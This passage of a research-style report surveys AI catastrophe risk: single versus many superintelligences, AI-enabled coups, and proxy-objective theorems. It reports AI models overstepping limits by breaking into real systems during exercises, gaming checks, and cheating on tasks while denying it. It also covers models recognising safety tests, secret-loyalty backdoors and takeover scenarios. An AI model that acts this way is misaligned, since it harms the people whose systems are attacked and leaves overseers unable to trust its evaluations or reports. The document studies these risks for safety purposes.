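Ten independent AIs are much better than one if a single aligned AI can protect people from the other nine, but much worse if a single misaligned AI can do irreparable harm whatever the others do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take a middle position and think humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs is aligned. The case for having many AIs also weakens as alignment improves. If each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, having ten instead of one raises the chance that at least one is aligned by only ten percentage points, but cuts the chance that all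 are aligned from 90% to 35%.

Real developers fall between the last two columns. Most train large neural networks on text and then refine them with feedback, but they use different data and reward different behaviour. The number of independent methods matters more than the number of AIs. If ten companies used only three independent methods, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 27%, compared with 65% for ten independent methods.

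Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that a long war between AIs could kill human bystanders. If such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble on a single AI. Peace between the AIs would not necessarily help people either. In Critch's Flash Economy scenario, three automated organisations avoid a fight by dividing up the planet.

### Whether one system would win anyway

People may not get to choose how many superintelligences there are, because the first one might attack its rivals before they can defend themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three lengths of time. The lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. The attack time is how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an undefended rival, and the defence time is how long the second needs to protect itself. A single AI wins if

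attack time < lag + defence time.

If the second AI is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, the first has 18 days to strike. The time an AI takes to become powerful does not affect this figure, because the simple model assumes it is the same for both.

Changing these figures can reverse the result. Suppose the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 days and the defence 3 days. On Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's assumptions about the spread around these averages, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. If the lag instead averages 60 days and the attack 6 days, a single winner is almost certain.

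A provisional argument that attacks will be quicker than defences comes from computer security. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find one at random. The defender has only a 1% chance of repairing the flaw the attacker found. A defender with the resources to find nearly all the flaws does far better, so heavy investment may shift the balance towards defence.

The leading AI developers of 2026 have similar test scores. In October, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported scores from an independent index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each had 53. Moonshot published Kimi's weights soon afterwards. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's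 own service. Many more developers offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

The gaps look larger when measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reported that on December 3 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

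In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, even three months is a long lag if an attack takes days, so having many competitors doesn't rule out a single winner. But the measured lags are only a rough guide, because they compare published models rather than AIs that act for themselves. The closest rival to a leading closed model is probably another closed model, which would lag less than any open one.

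### How AI could remove a check on coups

Anyone who tries to seize a state today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow illegal orders and officials have to keep the ministries running, and any of them may refuse or expose the plot. If a plot needs 100 people and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them keep quiet is only 0.6%. Real people's choices are not fully independent, because they watch what their colleagues do, but a plotter still has to win over many individuals.

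*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders could escape the check that human staff place on them by replacing those staff with AI. A hundred copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse, so a plotter would only need control of the model. Human staff protect the state because they don't all fail together, and independently trained superintelligences might protect humanity for the same reason.

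Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers, which involve different leaders:

- **Open loyalty:** heads of government and military commanders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- **Secret loyalty:** the leaders of an AI company could build systems that pass every security test but serve the company's leaders once an army has deployed them.
- **Exclusive access:** senior people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems for themselves, and use their skill at strategy, persuasion, cyberattack and weapons design to gain power until a coup becomes possible.

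Exclusive access is the risk factor most directly related to concentration. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their most advanced systems with several parties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Neither measure would work well if a single project had no serious rivals. They also recommend audits for secret loyalties and enforced rules against misuse, both of which a single project could adopt if its leaders allowed it.

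A plotter who relies on AI instead of human supporters also takes a risk, because the plotter has to trust the AI and remove the people who might have restrained it. If the AI is misaligned, the coup could become an AI takeover. Concentrating control could therefore raise the risk of a takeover in this way, even if it lowered that risk by slowing a race.

### One Western project or several

Some plans for governing AI would merge the leading Western projects into one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, compares this with keeping several. It concludes that the overall effect of merging is very unclear but probably harmful, because it would concentrate power. Forethought also published the report on coups, so the two are not independent evidence for this view.

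Merging Western AI companies into one project would end the races between them, although teams inside the project might still compete. It would also end some useful competition, since rival companies have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Governments might instead use regulation to reduce the harmful competition.

Merging American AI companies could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. Pooling their computer chips might extend the lead, which would make it easier to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. If a six-month lead grew to a year, for example, American developers would gain six months for safety work. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and bureaucracy might slow the merged American project. Politicians who had merged the companies to beat China might also refuse to pause when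 a pause was most needed.

The effect on security is uncertain for similar reasons. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a more tempting target. If it grew large enough, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more to protect models from less capable thieves than from China, which has great resources and would have a stronger motive to steal them.

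Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose its wrongdoing, less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and closer ties to the president. A government could limit the project's legal powers and require it to share its models. But officials can repeal such rules, whereas a company with competitors must keep selling good products to survive. Forethought had seen no plan that seemed nearly robust enough to restrain a project once it had become very powerful.

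This verdict depends on how likely other catastrophes are. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10% and acknowledges that many people's estimates are higher. Someone who put it at 50% could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer a merger if they thought it would slow the race. Forethought also concedes that several projects might be impossible to secure against theft, and that regulation might fail to restrain them.

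It argues that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project could carry out only the initial training and safety tests, while private companies adapted and sold models close to its best. Or several projects could continue but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. To prevent one company from gaining a decisive lead, a government could make it sell its competitors models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. These designs centralise training or approval without giving one organisation control over the rest.

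An international project could divide authority in another way, by having several governments oversee one developer. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) discusses the advantages and disadvantages. One plotter might find it harder to control several governments, but those governments would have to agree before acting on a warning.

### Five scenarios and ten endings

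Each of the five scenarios in *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has two endings.

| Scenario | Who leads | Better ending | Worse ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Many developers, some with open models | Progress stalls, and cheap AI spreads widely | Hackers use an open model after others remove its safeguards |
| Big AI | Five American companies | European and open alternatives keep the market competitive | Companies suspend services in Europe during a dispute over regulation |
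| Diplomacy | American and Chinese companies under joint limits | Researchers solve the main alignment problems, and a treaty licenses a few companies | Alignment research falls behind, and both governments loosen the limits |
| Arms race | An American and a Chinese state project | A nuclear standoff ends in an uneasy truce among three blocs | Automated forces fight over Taiwan |
| Take-off | A leading company in each country, plus open models | AI runs a prosperous world that mostly serves people | AI systems take over and build a joint successor |

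The scenarios include good and bad endings for both concentrated and dispersed development. This is only weak support for Forethought's view that the number of projects does not determine the outcome, because CFG wrote the endings and chose to give every scenario two.

The Arms race scenario illustrates the reaction Forethought fears. The United States secretly brings three companies into one project. When the Chinese government discovers this, it merges its own companies. China later proposes that both countries pause military AI development, but the United States refuses because it cannot verify that China would comply.

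In the worse ending of Take-off, which bears directly on the polarity argument, AI systems with different goals avoid open conflict because they fear mutual destruction. They negotiate in secret and build a successor, Descendent, that pursues a weighted compromise between their goals. A few of the systems still care about humans, so Descendent spares an area the size of North America. By 2196, 220 million people live there in comfort but are not allowed to leave.

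In this story, a sympathetic minority saves people's lives, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would hope, but it does not restore human control over the future. The story also shows how a bargain could merge many systems into one, a possibility that a model of attack and defence leaves out.

### What states believe about AI

Governments choose between concentrating and diffusing control over AI partly according to which catastrophe they expect. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) divides expert opinion into three groups.

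According to the dominance doctrine, the first country or company to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise its opponents' defences with little loss to itself. Automated research would widen even a small lead until nobody could catch up. A state that believes this has a strong reason to concentrate resources at home and stop rivals from developing advanced AI, perhaps by force.

Supporters of the extinction doctrine agree that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but they expect people to lose control of it, so they think winning the race to build it would not protect their own country. A government that held this view would want everyone, including itself, to stop development until researchers had solved alignment.

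The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over many human tasks without overturning economics or geopolitics. Its supporters worry about unemployment, inequality and manipulation. A state with this view would treat AI mainly as a matter of economic competition, and might see another country's attempts to block its research as an unprovoked attack.

Amadori and colleagues warn that such differences in belief could lead to conflict. Shared beliefs can be dangerous too, since two states that accept the dominance doctrine both have a reason to strike before the other wins. A state that doubts the doctrine may have to prepare for another state that acts on it. Evidence about alignment could change these policies, because the dominance and extinction doctrines differ mainly over whether anyone could keep control of a superintelligence.

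A democracy that won the race could also be overthrown from within. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence uses it to take over the state. An engineer or hacker might gain that control through a hidden backdoor, so even a trustworthy president would not be enough to prevent a coup.

The doctrines describe arguments better than they describe people. Amadori and colleagues associate essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic with the replacement doctrine, but also report that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10–25%. A government may hold several of these views at once, for example if its army plans for dominance while its labour ministry plans for replacement.

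### Shared limits as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to restrain the race without merging the companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki wanted developers to accept common limits measured by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman also wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

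Shared limits could make a single winner less likely. If the leaders had to wait at each limit, developers behind them could catch up, which would shorten the lag in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. But the limits would have to cover those developers too. If only today's leading companies agreed to them, an outsider three months behind could soon reach the same level and go past it.

Limits can also protect established companies from competition. In the better ending of CFG's Diplomacy scenario, a licensing treaty makes AI safer but concentrates power in the few companies that hold licences. OpenAI would have a commercial interest in such an outcome. That is a reason to have someone else set the limits, but it does not make the proposal wrong.

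Commercial interests also affect the argument over open models. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, warned in July 2026 that if open-weight models came to dominate, they could create "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI's leading models compete with open-weight ones. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, has an incentive to favour open models, because other organisations can run them on their own computers when Moonshot lacks the capacity to serve more customers.

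### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers could test whether AI systems from different developers fail independently. They could give several models the same situations and record when each one deceives its user or evades a restriction. If two models each fail in 10% of cases and their failures are independent, both would fail in about 1% of cases. If both failed in 8%, a second developer would add little protection. Models that recognise tests could hide shared failures, so a low overlap would be less conclusive than a high one.

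The balance between attack and defence may differ by field. Exercises could test whether defenders with AI repair software faster than attackers with similar AI can exploit it. A favourable result would support giving defensive cyber tools to many organisations, but it would be weak evidence about biological weapons, where one successful attack might spread around the world. A government could then restrict access to dangerous biological skills while encouraging competition in other fields.

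The most useful evidence about preventing coups would come from trying to defeat the safeguards. A team with a chief executive's level of access could plant a secret loyalty in a test model, and outside auditors could search for it. If the auditors usually failed, relying on a single project would be reckless, and buying from several suppliers would help only if they did not share a hidden flaw. If the auditors usually succeeded, and the leader could neither dismiss them nor suppress their findings, Forethought's main objection to a merger would be weaker.

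China's reaction to a merger is harder to test in advance. Smaller steps, such as a joint security programme for several American companies, would provide some evidence while the companies remained separate. If China pooled its own projects in response even to these steps, the United States could expect less extra time for safety work from a full merger.

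## Whether capable systems have stable goals to sort by

In arguing for having many superintelligences, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each AI as either aligned or misaligned. That makes sense only if an AI has a goal that stays much the same across situations. Taxonomies based on objectives rely on the same assumption, and they are useful for prevention only if people can discover the goal before the system is powerful enough to act on it.

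Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will have stable goals. According to a mathematical argument from 2026, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal will usually cause a catastrophe. Experiments published the same year suggest that when AI models fail at long tasks, they often behave inconsistently rather than pursue the wrong goal. The two findings are compatible, because the first applies only to systems with a fixed goal and the second concerns whether real systems have one.

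### How competence could cause a catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score an AI only on the outcomes it produces. With such an objective, a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can still reward an AI for curing it. The alternative is to score the AI's actions, as developers do when they train an AI to imitate people.

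In this model, the designer cannot describe human preferences exactly and gives the AI an approximate version, or proxy. The AI then learns how the world works and chooses the plan with the highest expected score on the proxy.

One way to define catastrophe is to compare an AI's performance with two baselines. The first is an AI that knows nothing about the world or what its designer wants, such as a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would fall over and lie there harmlessly. The second is an AI that understands the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal, such as a superintelligent robot that might rearrange the world into something people would not recognise. Performance is catastrophic if its average value falls below a threshold between the two baselines.

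This definition doesn't require any deaths, and with a threshold close to the first baseline, an AI would count as catastrophic if it did slightly worse than doing nothing. The result is alarming only if the gap between the baselines is very large, which Marklund and colleagues expect in complex environments.

Their main example is an AI that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective rewards few outages and good results in safety simulations. Most outages happen because sensors detect a problem and shut equipment down, so the AI makes the sensors less sensitive. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages become rarer, but the risk of a huge blackout grows. The danger comes from the AI's competence, because an AI that made random changes would probably never get them accepted. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but could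 not list every other trick in advance.

### How much a designer would have to specify

The first theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a safe proxy must contain. In a simplified case, where every outcome is either safe or unsafe, it is

information ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D(t, s).

Here p is the chance that any given outcome is achievable, t is the required chance of a safe result, and s is the chance that an arbitrary goal would produce one. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart t and s are.

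Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, and that 60% of possible plans are safe because most plans do very little. An AI that picks a plan at random is then safe 60% of the time, while one that expertly pursues an arbitrary goal is safe only 0.1% of the time. If the designer wants the expert AI to be safe at least half the time, D is about 4 bits and the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits.

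The total is so large because any single safe outcome is probably out of the AI's reach. The designer in effect has to list about a million safe outcomes before the AI can expect to find one it can achieve.

Four million bits may not be prohibitive. A person's choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million choices, which a large company could collect. Marklund and colleagues expect real systems to need vastly more. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding AI might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are rough illustrations, so although the theorem proves that a minimum exists, it doesn't show that the minimum is out of reach in practice.

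This result depends heavily on the assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But someone who objects to a blackout in one city will object to one in the next, so a second theorem groups outcomes that have the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping may not lower the minimum much, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. But if the AI had a one-in-ten chance of being able to achieve at least one outcome in any given group, the minimum in the example would fall from 4 million bits to 40.

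The theorem also assumes that people's preferences reveal nothing about which outcomes are achievable, and that the designer sets the proxy before the AI learns about its environment. A designer who could watch the AI and correct the proxy might need to specify much less at the start.

If these assumptions hold, almost any goal specified with too little information leads to catastrophe at very high capability. As with Turchin and Denkenberger's young systems, a taxonomy would then gain little from sorting bad goals by their details. It would be more useful to ask whether a system pursues a fixed outcome at all, which the theorem assumes. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, so it is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it. They leave open whether it might still behave as if it were.

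### Why a limited AI can do better

Another of their theorems, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an AI that optimises its proxy only up to a point. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will make the AI perform better on average than the harmless baseline. The main condition is that some of the plans that look best in advance are in fact better than others.

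In an invented example, an AI has 1,000 plans that look equally good beforehand. The true value is 0.6 for 500 of them, 0.4 for 499, and −1 for the last, which is a disaster. The proxy gives the good plans 2 points and the poor ones 0, but a loophole gives the disaster 5. More pressure makes the AI favour high-scoring plans more strongly.

| Optimisation pressure | Chance of a good plan | Chance of a poor plan | Chance of the disaster | Average true value |
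|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| Light (0.7) | 79% | 19.5% | 1.3% | 0.54 |
| Heavy (3) | 6% | Almost 0% | 94% | −0.91 |

Optimizing lightly for a proxy helps because the proxy is accurate for nearly all plans, but optimizing heavily makes the AI seek out the one plan for which the proxy is badly wrong.

The example also shows a weakness in judging safety by average value. Light pressure raises the average but makes the disaster 13 times as likely. If the disaster were human extinction, many people would reject that trade-off. Developers also can't use the theorem to find the right level of pressure. In practice they limit the pressure by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or by ending training early, and both methods can make the model less useful.

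### Wrong goals and random errors

Marklund and colleagues' AI never wavers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent real models are when they fail. They divided each model's error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose an AI should set a dial to 10. If it always chooses 13, the bias is 3 and the variance is zero. If it chooses 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its average is correct, so the bias is zero and the variance is 9. The total error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is 9 in both cases. "Error incoherence" is the share of that total that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first AI and 1 for the second.

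The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They used multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, real software repairs, and questions about risky behaviour, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The models, from the summer of 2025, were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

The clearest finding was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more random. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time researchers asked it about being disconnected.

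Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but about as random or more random on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a function. As the networks grew, bias shrank faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

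*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the share of a system's error that is random is a poor measure of how dangerous the system is. A superintelligence that made only a few tiny, random mistakes would score close to 1 and could still pursue a goal very effectively, while a broken program that always gave the same answer would score 0. The post adds that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias is not evidence about whether a system wants the wrong thing. In a reply, a member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

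A more important limitation for taxonomies is that researchers can measure bias only if they know the correct answer, so the method works poorly for open-ended goals and for goals a system hides. The method could not rule out Christiano's influence-seekers, which behave well until they have enough power.

Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people wanted. These gaps correspond roughly to inner and outer misalignment. Hägele and colleagues worry that if the objective is badly specified, the second gap will dominate as models become more capable, because greater capability removes the other errors. Their results therefore count more against stories in which an AI consistently pursues an arbitrary goal of its own than against Production Web, in which companies train systems to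 maximise output. In stories like Production Web, improving the AI would bring it closer to the systems in Marklund and colleagues' theorem.

### Why incoherence would look like an industrial accident

To take over the world, an AI would probably have to complete many steps toward the same goal. If a plan had 50 steps and each had an independent 5% chance of going off course, it would succeed only about 8% of the time. An accident may need only one wrong step. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

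The difference affects how far a failure spreads. Suppose 1,000 nuclear plants use copies of the same model. If the model has a systematic flaw, all the copies may fail in the same situation. If each copy instead has an independent 1% chance of a random error, about ten will fail. Ten meltdowns would still be terrible, but nothing would make the failed copies cooperate or resist being switched off.

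Backups also work better against random errors than against systematic ones. Combining up to 32 answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. A plant operator could combine 32 answers before deciding whether to open a valve, but doing so after opening it would not help. Most of the remedies for random errors are ones engineers already use against organisational accidents, such as independent checks and limits on irreversible actions.

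### What the models of 2026 have done

Models have since shown they can stick to a task for a long time. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The task was to find a piece of secret information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

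Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other copies or tried to evade oversight. It did identify recklessness (a willingness to risk harm to finish the task) and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on).

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, but the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw parts of the original evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

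An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. That may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

These incidents fit neither side of the dispute well. The models pursued one aim for many hours, unlike the distracted AI in the power plant, but the aim came from their instructions, and nothing suggests that it would have outlasted the exercise. The recurring faults were in how far the models would go to achieve an aim. A taxonomy should therefore record which limits a system respects as well as its goal, because the goal here, "complete the exercise", was what people had asked for and would not show the danger.

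Even these tendencies are matters of degree. In one simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. "Reckless" therefore describes a model's odds of causing harm in a given situation better than it describes a fixed character.

Confusion is not a full explanation either. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes acts destructively in service of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates it is aware at the time that it is breaking the rules. Other developers' models have similar problems. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, attempted unauthorised attacks more often than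 two earlier OpenAI models. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (July 2026) reports that all five models in another of the institute's studies cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

A goal that survived retraining would be stronger support for sorting by objective. To protect such a goal, a system would probably have to consider how its present actions affect its later training. OpenAI found that an internal model sometimes did this during reinforcement learning. Sometimes it avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and other times it noticed that possibility but went ahead anyway. It also sometimes asked developers to exclude its output from training or give that output a negative reward, which would be surprising from a system protecting a bad goal. These examples show that a model can reason about its own training,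 but they are not evidence that it has a lasting goal.

### When models recognise a test

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found in the four incidents. The newer models' better results are also hard to interpret, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave well in a real system, or they might wrongly decide that it is simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

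In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use. By June, Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). Researchers can count how often a model mentions being tested, but such counts can be too low because, according to Mythos 5's system card, that model does not always put its awareness into words.

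Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if reckless models can recognise the test. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is reckless, and that safe models always pass. If reckless models fail the test 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is reckless to 17%. If they learn to recognise the test and fail only 20% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 44%.

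In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that gives a reason for caution. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt also stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

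Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

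This may explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added sentence revealed both that it was a test and that the test was about behaviour. If so, a model's score depends partly on what it predicts the examiners want. It may look safer than it is if the prediction is right, or more dangerous if the prediction is wrong.

Records of what models do outside staged safety tests partly avoid this problem. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many kinds of evaluation, and found no further incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. But such records cover only situations that models have already encountered, so they cannot show what a system would do once nobody could stop it, which is when, according to Bostrom's argument, its goals matter most.

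## Which kinds of catastrophe can be prevented or contained

No test can show how an AI system would behave once nobody could stop it, so governments and developers have to plan without knowing. They can still ask how much precautions would lower the chance of a catastrophe, and what people could do after one began.

### How much experts expect precautions to help

Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts, from 37 countries, the question about precautions using the Delphi method. In this method, a panel answers the same questions several times and sees everyone's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds, which helps separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

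The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk in their own field over the five years to September 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts. The table shows the average chance of a catastrophic outcome for five of the 24 risks.

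| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The relative reduction for dangerous capabilities is 44% (the fall of 9.5 divided by the starting figure of 21.5). On these figures, precautions would roughly halve each risk. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, but none fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable.

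The order of these five risks hardly changes, but the gaps between them do. Power centralisation starts 3.5 points behind dangerous capabilities and ends one point behind. Competitive dynamics (races between companies or states) falls well behind the rest. In the full list, competitive dynamics and misalignment also drop below two risks that were not among the panel's five most severe under business as usual, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Experts gave similar reasons for the risks that persist: data centres will go on using energy, inequality has deep roots, and the companies that build AI are well placed to keep its benefits.

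Saeri and colleagues warn that a high figure has more room to fall than a low one, so a large drop does not prove that a risk is easy to reduce. But room to fall cannot fully explain the drops, because competitive dynamics started almost five points below dangerous capabilities and fell by about as much. Rounding could change each relative reduction by a few points, so competitive dynamics is the only clear exception among the five.

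Even that result may reflect how the question was posed more than the size of the risk. The researchers described the mitigation scenario in a single sentence because they feared details such as a share of GDP would sway the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. The scenario also assumes that companies and governments make an effort, although a race is one of the main reasons they might not. The 58% may indicate how much safer the world would be if people overcame most of the pressure to race, but it isn't evidence that they can.

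Different experts also rated different risks. Of the panel, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, 68 in competitive dynamics and 34 in environmental harm, so some of the differences between the risks' ratings may reflect who rated them. The uncertainty is large even within a group. Under business as usual, the 95% confidence interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation.

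The panel may also have been too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do, and that worried experts may be more likely to volunteer for such a study. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but with far stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The study did not ask which precautions would work or what they would cost, so it is more useful as evidence that experts expect considerable danger to remain than as a guide to spending.

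### Who is exposed and who has to act

The panel also rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. AI users and members of the public affected by AI had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but their responsibility ratings were at most moderate. Developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies had responsibility ratings of 4 or 5. The developers' vulnerability ratings were usually 3 or 4.

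This kind of gap between exposure and responsibility is normal. Airline passengers are more exposed to a crash than the engineers who design the aircraft, but the engineers are responsible for making it safe. Binding standards and liability give the engineers' employers strong reasons to protect passengers. Saeri and colleagues argue that the equivalent standards and liability rules for AI are new or missing. A developer that slows down to make its systems safer therefore bears the losses, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

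They also worry that developers and governments, the two groups with the most responsibility, could fail together. A developer under pressure from rivals has a reason to lobby for weaker rules, and a government that weakens the rules in response can no longer make up for the developer's lack of caution.

The panel rated companies that supply computing power and data at only 2 for vulnerability to most risks, and assigned them comparatively little responsibility. That may be fair for prevention, since these companies do not design the models, but it fits badly with emergency response. Anyone trying to stop a runaway system would probably need help from the owners of the data centres where it runs.

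### How researchers divide the danger

Prevention would be simpler if one scenario accounted for most of the danger. To find out whether specialists thought one did, Clarke, apc (Alexis Carlier) and Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They contacted 135 researchers, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause.

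Three of the scenarios were forms of AI takeover: a single hostile superintelligence, and the two stories in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, one about AI pursuing easily measured goals and the other about influence-seeking AI. The others were a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios". The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios".

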